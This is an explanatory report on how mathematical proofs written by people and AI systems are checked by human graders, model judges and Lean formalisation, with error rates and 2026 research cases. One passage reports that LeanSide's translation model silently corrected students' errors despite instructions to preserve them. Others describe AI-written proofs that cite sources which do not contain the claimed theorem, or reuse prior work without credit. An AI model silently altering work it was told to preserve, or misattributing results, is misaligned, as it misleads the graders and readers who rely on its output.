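Missing cases are harder to notice than wrong statements because the reader has to spot something the proof leaves out. The litmus test lists this error as "Wrong Division" and gives the example of sorting functions into always positive, always zero and always negative, which omits every function that changes sign.

One LeanPRM proof has a subtler omission. The problem is to show that among 1985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 26, the product of some four is a perfect fourth power. The usual argument records whether each of the nine primes below 26 has an even or odd exponent in each number. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and the product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square. One can therefore keep removing such pairs until at most 512 numbers are left, which gives at least 737 pairs. Among the square roots of these pairs' products, two must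 again share a pattern, so the product of the four numbers in those two pairs is a fourth power.

Lean stopped at the sentence that counts the pairs, and the model classed it as an unjustified assumption. But that sentence does explain the count, and a grader would probably accept it. The error is in the next sentence, which collects the square roots into a set and assumes that the set has as many elements as there are pairs. Two pairs can have the same root. For example, 105 × 420 and 70 × 630 both equal 210², so the set contains 210 only once. The omission is easy to repair, because these four numbers already multiply to 210⁴.

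The Lean line for the earlier sentence appears to count roots the same way, which would explain why it failed while the prose was still sound. Two of the four commercial models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, objected at the later sentence, and the other two accepted the whole proof. A tired grader might do the same, and even a judge who noticed the problem could have passed the proof under the Open Proof Corpus's rules.

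Some evidence suggests that experts are good at noticing a missing assumption. Gonzalez and colleagues describe proofs about the dual of a graph drawn in the plane. The argument needs the graph to be connected, but the proofs never assume this. The human expert gave them half marks, and the model judges did not penalise the omission properly.

#### Computation, constructions and answers

Unlike the other classes of error, faulty algebra, wrong bounds and errors with remainders can be settled by calculating. Whether a grader does so probably depends on the length of the calculation. A wrong sign in a short inequality is easy to spot, but few people will multiply out a page of coordinates. Models seem to be good at checking calculations. When a LeanPRM proof had a wrong coefficient in a long identity, all four commercial models flagged the step.

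A wrong construction is often easy to test, and a grader with the official solution usually knows what the answer should be. Even so, the o3-based grader gave too much credit to a solution to Problem 2 of the 2025 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad that rewrote a condition incorrectly and claimed that a whole range of pairs (a, b) always satisfied it. Nothing published suggests that human graders often make the same mistake.

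#### Overlooked or allowed

In many cases the grader saw the omission and let it pass. Unlike a Lean check, the olympiad policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) distinguishes minor omissions, where a competent reader can readily supply the routine details, from substantial ones, where a nontrivial argument is missing or invalid.

The small models trained on LeanPRM may have learned Lean's stricter standard. ProcessBench, an older test of finding the first wrong step in short solutions, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. As one LeanPRM model trained further, its premature objections on that test rose from 158 to 379. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference in standards explains most of their weaker result on ProcessBench, but they have not checked the premature objections by hand.

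Disputes over proofs that people had passed show how hard it is to decide whether a proof is acceptable. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) took 15 proofs that a human grader had passed and cheaper model judges had failed, and asked GPT-5.5 to mark them without seeing either verdict. GPT-5.5 agreed with the judges on eight and with the human on seven. Some of the study's disputes were about conventions, such as whether a contestant at the IMO may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The grader may have missed errors in the eight proofs, but a second model's opinion is not enough to establish that.

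## Sound proofs that Lean-based checking rejects: LeanSide and FATE

In LeanPRM, a model decided which Lean failures were false alarms, while two other projects used people. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) compared a Lean-based checker's verdicts on student proofs with those of experts. In *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025), experts worked out why models' Lean code failed when the informal proof behind it was correct. Neither project used accepted olympiad proofs, so the rates below are indirect evidence about them.

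### LeanSide: student proofs in linear algebra

LeanSide checks proofs by students who know no Lean. Guo and colleagues used it in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course and analysed 23 two-hour sessions in which students wrote proofs, read the system's feedback and revised. The problems are short by olympiad standards. One asks for a proof that if a symmetric matrix A satisfies xᵀAx ≥ 0 for every vector x, then its diagonal entries are nonnegative. (Take x to be a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.)

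The check follows the student's own steps. A language model splits the proof into its smallest claims and works out what vague words refer to. LeanSide then turns each claim into the statement of a Lean lemma, and a prover tries to prove the lemmas one by one, using Lean's error messages to retry. If it proves them all, it tries to combine them into a proof of the whole problem. Students were waiting for the result, so the team used fast but weaker models and gave the prover a library of small lemmas for the expected solutions. They tested the library on full-mark proofs from past exams and added lemmas where the prover failed.

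Students submitted 137 proofs. The experts judged 56 fully correct, 57 to contain an error, and 24 correct as far as they went but unfinished. LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 27 percent (15 of 56), with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 40 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the proofs are successive versions of the same attempt.

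Lean may not have caused all four "incomplete" verdicts, because LeanSide also gives that verdict when the combined proof compiles but the prover needed more than two lemmas that match items in the course's marking rubric. Without those four, the rate is 20 percent.

The experts also judged the individual steps, apart from four that were too ambiguous:

| Experts' verdict | Steps | Unfaithful translations | Wrong verdicts on faithful translations |
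|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 40 of 1,020 rejected |
| Wrong | 117 | 22 | 1 of 95 accepted |

The experts followed the rubric and counted a mathematically valid step as "wrong" if it did not match the rubric's level of detail.

The 40 false alarms had two main causes. Sometimes the prover could not prove a true claim because the student had used an unusual approach or stated a fact that no expected solution used, and the library had nothing to help. In other cases, the student left out something a human reader would take for granted. For example, a student who writes P = UΣV in a problem about matrices may not give the matrices' sizes, and the translation may then treat the letters as real numbers. Guo and colleagues count this as a wrong verdict but concede that they could also have called it an unfaithful translation.

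Only 4 percent of correct steps failed, but one failed step is enough to fail a proof. The submissions had about 8.5 steps on average. If correct steps failed independently at the measured rate, the share of correct proofs with at least one false alarm would be

1 − (1 − 40/1020)^8.5 ≈ 0.29

The observed share was 20 percent, perhaps because false alarms cluster in a few proofs. The same formula gives 70 percent for a 30-step proof. To wrongly reject only 2 percent of sound 30-step proofs, a checker could reject only about one sound step in 1,500.

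#### Errors that the translation repaired

LeanSide missed one error in 95, which looks excellent. It had classified the incorrect step as a repetition of something already known, and it does not check such steps, so the miss was not a failure of the kernel.

But the 95 leave out the 22 wrong steps that LeanSide mistranslated. In 12 of these, the model silently corrected the student's mistake, although the team had instructed it to preserve mistakes. For example, a student might forget a transpose and so multiply two matrices whose sizes do not match. Lean will not compile that statement, so the model revises it until it compiles, which puts the transpose back.

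If all 12 corrected steps then passed, LeanSide missed 13 of the 117 wrong steps, or 11 percent. If all 22 mistranslated steps passed, it missed 23, or 20 percent. The true share of missed errors therefore lies between 1 and 20 percent, depending on how many mistranslated steps Lean accepted.

As a safeguard, LeanSide translates each Lean claim back into prose and shows it beside the student's step. Students often discovered their mistake because the two differed. They were less careful with steps that already had a green mark, and overlooked three unfaithful translations, usually for that reason. Anyone who checked a large batch of olympiad proofs without such a comparison would not notice these repairs.

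### Students and models as authors

Some of LeanSide's false alarms should be rarer when models write the proofs. Students submitted half-formed ideas, partly to see how the system would respond, and one called a proof "hand-wavy". Models usually write a finished solution and state what each variable is. They also seem less likely to multiply matrices whose sizes do not match, so the translation would have fewer obvious slips to repair.

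Olympiad proofs would be harder to check in other ways. Each problem is new, so nobody has a library of lemmas for its expected solutions, or a set of full-mark exam scripts to test one on. The steps are also harder and the proofs longer. Guo and colleagues warn that their system works better in linear algebra and optimisation than in other areas.

Students can also explain what they meant. They recognised 99 percent of the inaccurate feedback as inaccurate, so their objections are an easy way to find false alarms. One student rejected a message about a "conjugate transpose" because the course used only real numbers. The student resubmitted the same unfinished proof, and this time the prover succeeded. Asking a model to clarify its proof is less useful, because it may produce a better argument than the one the graders read.

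Guo and colleagues expect the false alarms to decrease with stronger provers such as Aristotle, which is now available. FATE gives some idea of how much the prover matters.

### FATE: correct algebra, unusable Lean

FATE is a series of algebra problems stated in Lean. FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours exams or graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. In the November 2025 tests, each model had 64 independent attempts at each problem and had to write the whole proof in each attempt without feedback from Lean. The best models proved 3 percent of FATE-H, and no model proved any problem in FATE-X.

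Most of the models first wrote an informal proof and then translated it into Lean. Experts read one informal proof per problem from each of four models. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, did best, with correct proofs for 71 of the FATE-H problems and 33 of the FATE-X problems. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, working under time pressure, solved 73 percent of FATE-H and 21 percent of FATE-X. None of DeepSeek-R1's Lean proofs succeeded on either set, so using them to check its informal proofs would have rejected every correct one, a false-alarm rate of 100 percent.

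For FATE-H, the experts also counted the kinds of error in the Lean code that followed a correct informal proof. One attempt could contain several kinds.

| Error in the Lean code | DeepSeek-R1, 71 attempts | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 39 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused Mathlib names | 70 | 35 |
| Poor command of Lean | 70 | 36 |
| Altered file header | 63 | not assessed |
| Unfinished steps, repetition, unmatched brackets and the like | 18 | 19 |
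| Code inconsistent with the informal proof | 0 | 3 |

Mathlib's theorem that a maximal ideal is prime is called `Ideal.IsMaximal.isPrime`. A model working from memory might instead write a plausible name such as `Ideal.prime_of_maximal` (an invented example). The mathematics is right, but Lean rejects the line because no theorem has that name.

The code almost always followed the informal proof, so unfaithful translation explains very few of these failures. Lean could not test the argument in a file full of invented names, so rejecting such a file doesn't show whether the informal proof is sound. Some of the proofs the experts passed may contain errors that working code would have exposed.

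#### How far provers have improved

These figures are out of date. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (December 2025), a paper by the prover's developers, reports that the system proved 80 percent of FATE-H and 33 percent of FATE-X. An earlier version with a large computing budget had already exceeded the 3 percent figure, proving 35 percent of FATE-H and 9 percent of FATE-X.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved 90 of the 100 FATE-X problems and all six IMO 2026 problems. The software, also called h1, lets a model edit a Lean file and search Mathlib, and it compiles every edit. The model keeps working until an independent check accepts the proof or it reaches its spending limit. This directly addresses the two main causes of failure in FATE, because an invented name produces an error at once and the model can look up the right one.

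These are theorem-level results, however, and results for proof formalisation are more relevant here. On the RLMEval test, *Turing Agent* (2026) reports single-attempt success rates of 82.66 percent for its own system with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 86.69 percent for Claude Code, a general coding agent. If the informal proofs in that test are sound, the two systems wrongly rejected about 17 and 13 percent of them, respectively.

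Even work on "proof formalisation" may not check that the formal proof follows the informal one. *PROOFBRIDGE* (Jana, Kale et al., 2025) counts a translated proof as semantically correct if Lean accepts it and the formal *theorem* is equivalent to the informal one. The steps of the two proofs need not match. *AIProver* does not score the faithfulness of proofs, on the grounds that no reliable check exists yet.

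Whether a single step fails to check also depends heavily on the tool. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) breaks textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 steps and supplies a Lean proof of each step. It also introduces a lightweight checker with 18 commands and its own small theorem library. With that checker, automatic solving and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol together proved only 29.6 percent of the steps. The remaining steps also have Lean proofs, so the failure to prove them with the lightweight checker is not evidence against the textbook.

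An audit in *Formal Conjectures* (2026) found that 4 of 100 formal statements were unprovable. Lean-based checking would reject every sound proof of those four problems, even with a better prover.

### A checker that may leave the question open

One response to false alarms is to stop treating a missing Lean proof as a negative verdict. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) do this in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* with CovCal, a method that judges final answers rather than proofs. It either accepts an answer, with a bound on the error rate, or abstains.

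For each problem, a small model writes 32 solutions. CovCal groups them by final answer, and the system translates the four most common answers into Lean statements and tries to prove each. Suppose 20 solutions give 1/2 and 8 give 3/4. If Lean proves only the statement for 1/2, that answer leads its strongest unproved rival by 12/32. If Lean proves only the statement for 3/4, the lead is −12/32, and it is more likely that the proof succeeded because the translation was faulty. CovCal accepts a proved answer only if this lead is large enough and if enough of the 32 solutions have answers whose statements Lean could read and prove.

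The test used 378 short-answer problems from MATH-500, a set of school competition problems. When at least three quarters of the solutions to a problem had a proved answer, the most common proved answer was right 96 percent of the time. When fewer than a quarter did, it was right 20 percent of the time, though only about ten such problems had any proof. Lean can accept a proof of a wrong answer if the formal statement doesn't faithfully express the problem, as with Magenta's false certificates. Bourigault and colleagues estimate from one person's audit of 45 examples that only about 43 percent of the proved statements were faithful.

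#### How the bound works

The bound comes from 151 calibration problems with known answers. CovCal counts how many answers a rule accepts and how many of those are wrong, then calculates an upper limit on the rule's long-run error rate. The team wanted an error rate of at most 15 percent, with 95 percent confidence. By the same calculation as for a run of confirmed IMO proofs, a rule that makes no errors needs 19 accepted answers to meet that target.

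The cautious version of the method tries 125 rules on the same calibration problems and picks the best. Because one of these rules may look good by luck, the method divides the permitted 5 percent chance of a wrong limit by 125. A rule then needs 49 accepted answers without an error. The first translation model led to a Lean proof for only 28 percent of problems, or about 42 out of 151, which would have been too few even without errors. The cautious version therefore abstained in all 20 random divisions of the data. A second version chooses its rule on 76 separate problems and tests only that rule, so it doesn't need the correction. It succeeded in 12 of the 20 divisions.

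Using Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained for Lean, as the translator raised the share of problems with a proof to 79 percent. The cautious version then succeeded in 17 of 20 divisions. It accepted about 48 percent of the problems and was right on 98 percent of those.

It is less clear how much Lean contributed. The most common answer was right 91 percent of the time, and CovCal mainly accepts answers that many solutions agree on. The bound also applies only to accepted answers. Bourigault and colleagues prove that Lean's output alone cannot determine whether a chosen answer is correct while a rival answer remains unresolved.

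A similar bound for olympiad proofs would need a calibration set in which people had judged each proof's soundness more reliably than ordinary grading does. The bound would hold only for new proofs that resemble that set. Researchers could already adopt the simpler part of the idea, which is to report unconfirmed proofs as unresolved.

### What a failed formalisation implies

The chance that a failed check points to a real flaw depends on how many accepted proofs are flawed, as well as on the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 5 percent of accepted proofs contain a flaw, that the check flags every flaw, and that it also flags sound proofs at LeanSide's rate of 15 in 56. All three numbers are assumptions when applied to olympiad proofs. Out of 1,000 accepted proofs, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound:

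- true flags: 50
- false flags: 950 × 15/56 ≈ 254
- share of flags that are real: 50 / (50 + 254) ≈ 16 percent

About one flag in six would mark a real flaw. If the false-alarm rate fell to 2 percent, there would be 19 false flags, and 50 of the 69 flags, or 72 percent, would mark real flaws.

The share also depends on how many proofs are assumed to be flawed. In the table below, 15 percent is a round figure for the recent proof-formalisation results, and the 12 percent of proofs assumed to be flawed is a rough estimate from the Open Proof Corpus.

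| Accepted proofs with a flaw | Real flags at 27% false alarms | at 15% | at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 6% | 34% |
| 5% | 16% | 26% | 72% |
| 12% | 34% | 48% | 87% |

If 5 percent of proofs are flawed, most flags are correct only if the false-alarm rate is below about 5.3 percent. Flags were more likely to be correct for the students in LeanSide, because more than half of their proofs were wrong or unfinished. A checker that is useful in a classroom can therefore be a poor way to find errors in proofs that graders have already passed.

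The assumption that the check flags every flaw is generous. If it missed a fifth of them, which is the worst case for LeanSide's individual steps, it would flag at most 40 of the 50 flawed proofs, and about one in seven flagged proofs would actually be flawed. The other 10 flawed proofs would be among the roughly 706 that passed, so 1.4 percent of those would be flawed.

Repeated attempts can reduce false alarms, as the student with the conjugate transpose found. If attempts failed independently, a second one would cut a 27 percent false-alarm rate to about 7 percent. But DeepSeek-R1 failed all 64 attempts on every FATE-H problem, so repetition does not remove failures that share a cause. Each new attempt also adds a chance that the translation will silently correct a real error in the proof.

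People would use their time better by starting with the steps that Lean refuted. For these, as for Aristotle's disproved lemmas, they only have to check the translation into Lean. Steps that Lean could neither prove nor refute need a full reading, because some contain gaps and others are sound.

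## Research-level proofs in 2026: First Proof and OpenAI's Lean-checked results

Graders who disagree about a step in an olympiad proof can consult the official solution, but a new research proof usually has none, and often only a few specialists can read it. Two groups of results from 2026 help show whether olympiad performance predicts how reliable such proofs are. One comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research. The other is a series of results from OpenAI, most of which came with Lean proofs.

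Nobody appears to have rechecked one model's accepted proofs in both settings, so undetected errors can't be compared directly. Success rates are easier to compare. On the 2026 USAMO, a jury of models gave GPT-5.4 about 95 percent. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that spring in which mathematicians tried ten of their own research problems on several models, including GPT-5.4 with a 30-minute limit. No model solved any of the ten. The gap is partly by design, because the organisers wanted problems that standard methods could not solve and dropped two candidates that were too close to published results.

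### February: six likely proofs, then five

The first round of First Proof had no graders. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, eleven mathematicians published ten problems on 5 February and released their own solutions on 14 February. In the mathematicians' own tests, language models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two.

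OpenAI spent the week running an unreleased model with feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues believed six of their ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. By the time Scientific American's article appeared, mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. On 6 March, The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI, after hearing from experts, believed at least five were correct.

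The lower count suggests that one proof failed within about three weeks. Scientific American doesn't name the doubtful proof or the people who questioned it, so it is unclear who found the flaw and exactly when. One failure in six would also be too little data to estimate the long-run failure rate well, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 64 percent. OpenAI picked the six proofs itself and no referee had graded them, so they were not accepted proofs in the usual sense.

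The February solutions would have been hard to grade. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some of them nearly impossible to vet. According to Scientific American, most outside submissions were very convincing nonsense, and experts began questioning several credible-looking ones almost as soon as the official answers were out.

### June: thirty referees

For the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues made the rules much more like those of an exam. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had checked. The organisers ran four AI systems on their own servers. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to write up to 12 pages on each, without human help.

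Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, agreed to referee the solutions. They met at Harvard for two days and read solutions labeled with random animal names, so they did not know which system had written which. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. The editors then made a single decision on each solution.

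A referee who found an error had to judge whether an expert could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. If so, the solution needed only minor revisions, which counted as a pass. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus similarly passed proofs with flaws that were easy to fix. Poor citations could not lower the grade of a correct and comprehensible solution below minor revisions.

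| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

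Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil did best, with six passing solutions. It had no solution to Problem 6 because of server errors at OpenAI, and the organisers think it plausible that it would otherwise have passed that one too. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives its score as "six or seven" but attributes the uncertainty to the unclear line between minor and major revisions. Momus's score is probably too low, since its developers report that timeouts or a similar fault corrupted parts of its run.

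A solution could pass without fully answering the problem, an outcome with no obvious place in an olympiad marking scheme. In Problem 3, non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability p. The question is for which p the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p. The problem's authors had proved this only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but suspected it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for every positive integer k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees passed this solution because its mathematics was correct and partly new, even though it missed the authors' main idea.

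#### Detail in the easy parts, gaps in the hard ones

According to many of the referees' reports, the systems worked through routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". This pattern is familiar from olympiad scripts. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 replaced the crucial step with a vague paragraph and several irrelevant citations.

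A citation can also hide a gap in a research proof, which rarely happens in contests. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4 cited an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, for a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved. Guth's paper does not contain that theorem, and all three referees noticed the error.

ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5, about a randomly driven equation, contained a subtler error. The argument needed a property to hold from *every* starting point. The solution cited a result as if it guaranteed this, but the result holds only for *almost every* starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. The solution had presented this as the key point. All three referees rejected it, though Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

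In other cases the cited fact may be true. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 relied on a supposedly known fact about flags of valuated matroids, which are combinatorial structures. One of its citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. This is a gap in the strict sense, and much larger than those olympiad graders normally have to consider.

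A Lean proof must state every cited result it doesn't prove, either as an axiom or as an assumption of the theorem. This helps only if someone reads them. If a pipeline accepted cited results as assumptions without checking them, ChatGPT's argument for Problem 4 would compile, because it would assume what it was supposed to prove.

Referees caught all of these errors. The organisers published the results on 10 June, two days after grading ended, so their paper doesn't cover errors found later. The referees could have missed some. UCLA's solution to Problem 6 passed as essentially flawless, but one referee found its technical arguments so tangled that they were quite difficult to check line by line. Even if later readers confirmed all 17 passing solutions, that result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16 percent.

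### Errors that authors corrected in their own papers

Published papers that their authors later corrected are a more direct source of undetected errors. Barkallah and colleagues used such papers to test their method of rewriting proofs as separate modules. They searched for mathematics papers posted online between 2023 and 2025 whose revision notes mention a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition, checked the candidates by hand, and kept 100 papers with 109 known errors.

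Some of the errors were harmless. In a paper on dynamical systems, another mathematician pointed out a miscalculation in a lemma, but the main results still held after it was corrected. But in a paper on real algebraic surfaces, the author overlooked one equation in the proof of Lemma 5. According to the correction, this affects the main result, and it is not known whether that result is true.

The collection includes only papers whose authors found and disclosed an error, so it cannot be used to estimate how many papers contain errors. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, read each paper eight times, and an error counted as found if any reading raised it. The model still missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors, whether it read the original text or the modular version. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of those may have been right.

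With the same model and number of readings, both methods found around 90 percent of the wrong steps in 200 model-written proofs of olympiad and Putnam problems. This is the closest thing to a measured comparison between contest proofs and research papers, and it suggests that errors are much easier to miss in the papers. But the texts differ in more than difficulty, since models wrote the contest proofs, people wrote the papers, and the contest proofs were already divided into labelled steps.

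Barkallah and colleagues also turned the June referees' reports into a test. They excluded one system whose proofs each contained many errors, and kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The reports identified 24 errors in the flawed solutions. GPT-5.5 found 54 percent of these when it read the solutions directly and 66 percent when it checked the modules, or 71 percent with repeated checks. They treated the referees' lists as complete, so a real error that the model found but every referee missed would count as a false alarm.

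Barkallah and colleagues chose prose over Lean because the formal libraries lack much of modern research mathematics, and formalising a paper can take experts months or years.

### Gaps that appeared during formalisation

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes software that takes the slower route with the help of the paper's own authors. One agent divides the paper into statements, and another looks for errors and ambiguous wording. The software proposes repairs, asks the authors before it substantially changes a main result, and then proves the revised statements in Lean. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers:

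| Subject of the paper | Results | Needed revision | Outcome in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effects in extreme events | 7 | 5 | All 7 proved after revision |
| Neural causal models | 29 | 15 | 20 proved; 2 refuted with no repair that kept the claim |
| Optimal transport | 12 | 0 | All 12 proved as printed |

Across the three papers, 20 of the 48 results (42 percent) needed some revision. This is not an error rate for research in general, because three papers by the tool's own developers are not a random sample and the results within a paper depend on one another. In the first paper, for example, two original errors caused problems in all five results, although three of the proofs also had their own errors.

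One of the two original errors shows that such a mistake can look natural. The paper estimates the effect of a treatment when some hidden noise is extreme. It assumes that, among otherwise similar people, the outcome each would have under treatment does not depend on who actually receives it, and that the noise does not depend on who receives it either. But the proof needs a stronger version of the first assumption, which must also hold among people with the same level of noise.

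It need not. Suppose that when the noise is large, treated people have large outcomes but untreated people would have had small outcomes under treatment. Both groups can still have the same overall distribution of outcomes, which satisfies the paper's assumptions. In the counterexample the software found, the paper's formula gives an effect of 3/2, but the true effect is 3/4. The developers repaired the result by adding the stronger assumption and a few other conditions.

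This error would be an unjustified assumption in LeanPRM's classification. A language model, rather than Lean, found it while reading the prose, before the software had written any Lean code. Lean's main contribution was to confirm the repaired theorem. In this paper the software also spelled out 94 interpretations that the text had left implicit, and writing the Lean statements raised four further questions that only the authors could answer.

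*PaperFormalizer* compares each cited result with its source and lists those it assumes without proof. The Lean version of the seven-result paper took about 26,000 lines, plus 2,500 from the authors' own library.

### OpenAI's results with Lean proofs

Human readers and Lean have both confirmed one of OpenAI's 2026 theorems. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a certain grid was close to the best arrangement. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a better one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof.

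A formal Lean proof of the counterexample followed, in plby's repository *Erdos90*. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reports that on 26 June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced a complete version that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. The construction relies on class field theory, a large and difficult part of number theory. The writer had co-organised a summer school on formalising that theory in 2025, when formalising its global part still seemed like a fantasy.

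The human readers accepted a written proof, and Lean accepted a proof of the same theorem. Nobody knew beforehand whether Erdős's conjecture was false, so a Lean check of the theorem, if it is faithfully stated, is much more informative than it would be for an olympiad problem. Such a check settles whether the conjecture is false even if the written proof has a bad step.

#### Proofs by the model, formalised by the model

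On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results, including better bounds on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean.

The model could have repaired a flaw in the written argument while formalising it, as Aristotle did at the 2025 IMO, so readers who want to learn the method still have to check the prose.

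One complaint about the August results concerns missing credit, which a Lean check would not detect. According to Scientific American, the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI presented it as its own. The June referees had found the same fault in First Proof, where solutions to Problem 2 reused Richard Schwartz's terminology and labels without proper credit.

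In September, OpenAI announced a much more famous result, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", or break down in finite time. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found the proof in about 88 hours and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. Quanta Magazine wrote that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, but still treated it as subject to further scrutiny. Seventeen hours left people very little time to compare the formal statement with the equations as mathematicians understand them, so much of that work had to come afterwards.

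#### 722 manuscripts and partial coverage

OpenAI released 722 papers on 6 October. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that the models spent an average of three hours on each result and that many of the papers came with Lean proofs. He objects that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could check the papers. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he compares this to trusting an authority, because he has not convinced himself that they are true.

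In the June round, 30 referees took two days to read 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of one referee's time per solution. At that rate, checking all 722 papers for errors would take about 1,100 days of expert reading. Referees could instead read a random sample of the papers with Lean proofs and another of those without, and compare the number of serious errors. The two groups would probably also differ in subject, because some areas are easier to formalise than others.

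A Lean proof may also cover only part of a paper's claims. On 4 December, OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They describe "exotic" spheres, which have the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the papers claim that infinitely many exotic spheres exist, while the Lean proof concerns only one. One would disprove the conjecture but would not show that there are infinitely many.

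Early reports disagree about whether anyone had run even that proof. GeekRadar cites a build report in which Lean accepted the central theorem. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, wrote that nobody had run it and that no independent topologist had checked the 177-page main paper. Both articles are dated 5 December, so the build may have been run after Faisal's article and before GeekRadar's. Until a specialist confirms the formal statement, the result is best treated as a claim.

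### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Another of the ten August results is a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, but a critic says that the Lean code does not prove what OpenAI claims. The conjecture concerns groups, which are sets with an operation such as addition. From any group one can build a *group von Neumann algebra*, an algebra of operators that keeps only some information about the group. Alain Connes conjectured that two different groups can never have the same algebra if both are rigid infinite groups that satisfy two conditions, called ICC and property (T).

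Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, explains the idea behind OpenAI's counterexample, which he calls a binary-carry construction. A small example shows how the algebra can lose information. Write the numbers 0 to 3 in binary and add them in two ways:

- *With carrying*, discarding anything beyond two digits: 01 + 01 = 10, and one has to add 01 to itself four times to get back to 00.
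- *Without carrying*, adding each digit separately: 01 + 01 = 00, and every number added to itself gives 00.

These two four-element groups are different, but their algebras are the same. Finite groups do not satisfy Connes's conditions, so this example does not refute the conjecture. According to Zhou, OpenAI attached much larger groups of this kind to a common infinite group, so that the algebras still match. One of the resulting groups has elements that return to the start only after four steps and another has none, so the two groups are different.

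The objection appeared in a paper on PhilArchive, an online archive for philosophy. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the paper's abstract on the social network Mathstodon. In it, the critic reports tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and finding two independent failures. The critic also reports that Lean has accepted formal versions of both objections, and concludes that the conjecture remains open.

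Checking the code in Lean cannot show which side is right. If both sets of code compile with only the standard axioms, their theorems cannot contradict each other unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, so at least one side must be misdescribing what it has proved about the conjecture. To find out which, someone who knows von Neumann algebras has to compare the Lean definitions with the standard ones.

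Other evidence makes it likely that the conjecture is false. Zhou constructed a different pair of groups with the same algebra and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. His construction keeps the same ingredients and changes only how they are combined. He also says that OpenAI's groups satisfy both of Connes's conditions. Zhou thanks several mathematicians for comments, including Cyril Houdayer, who formulated a narrower version of the conjecture, and Yehuda Shalom, whose work on property (T) the proof cites.

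That support is limited because Zhou's paper is a preprint, GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools found most of the construction, and Lean checked only selected parts. Both counterexamples also use the same general principle, so they are not completely independent. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* lists the conjecture as disproved, but it cites OpenAI's result, so it adds no separate check.

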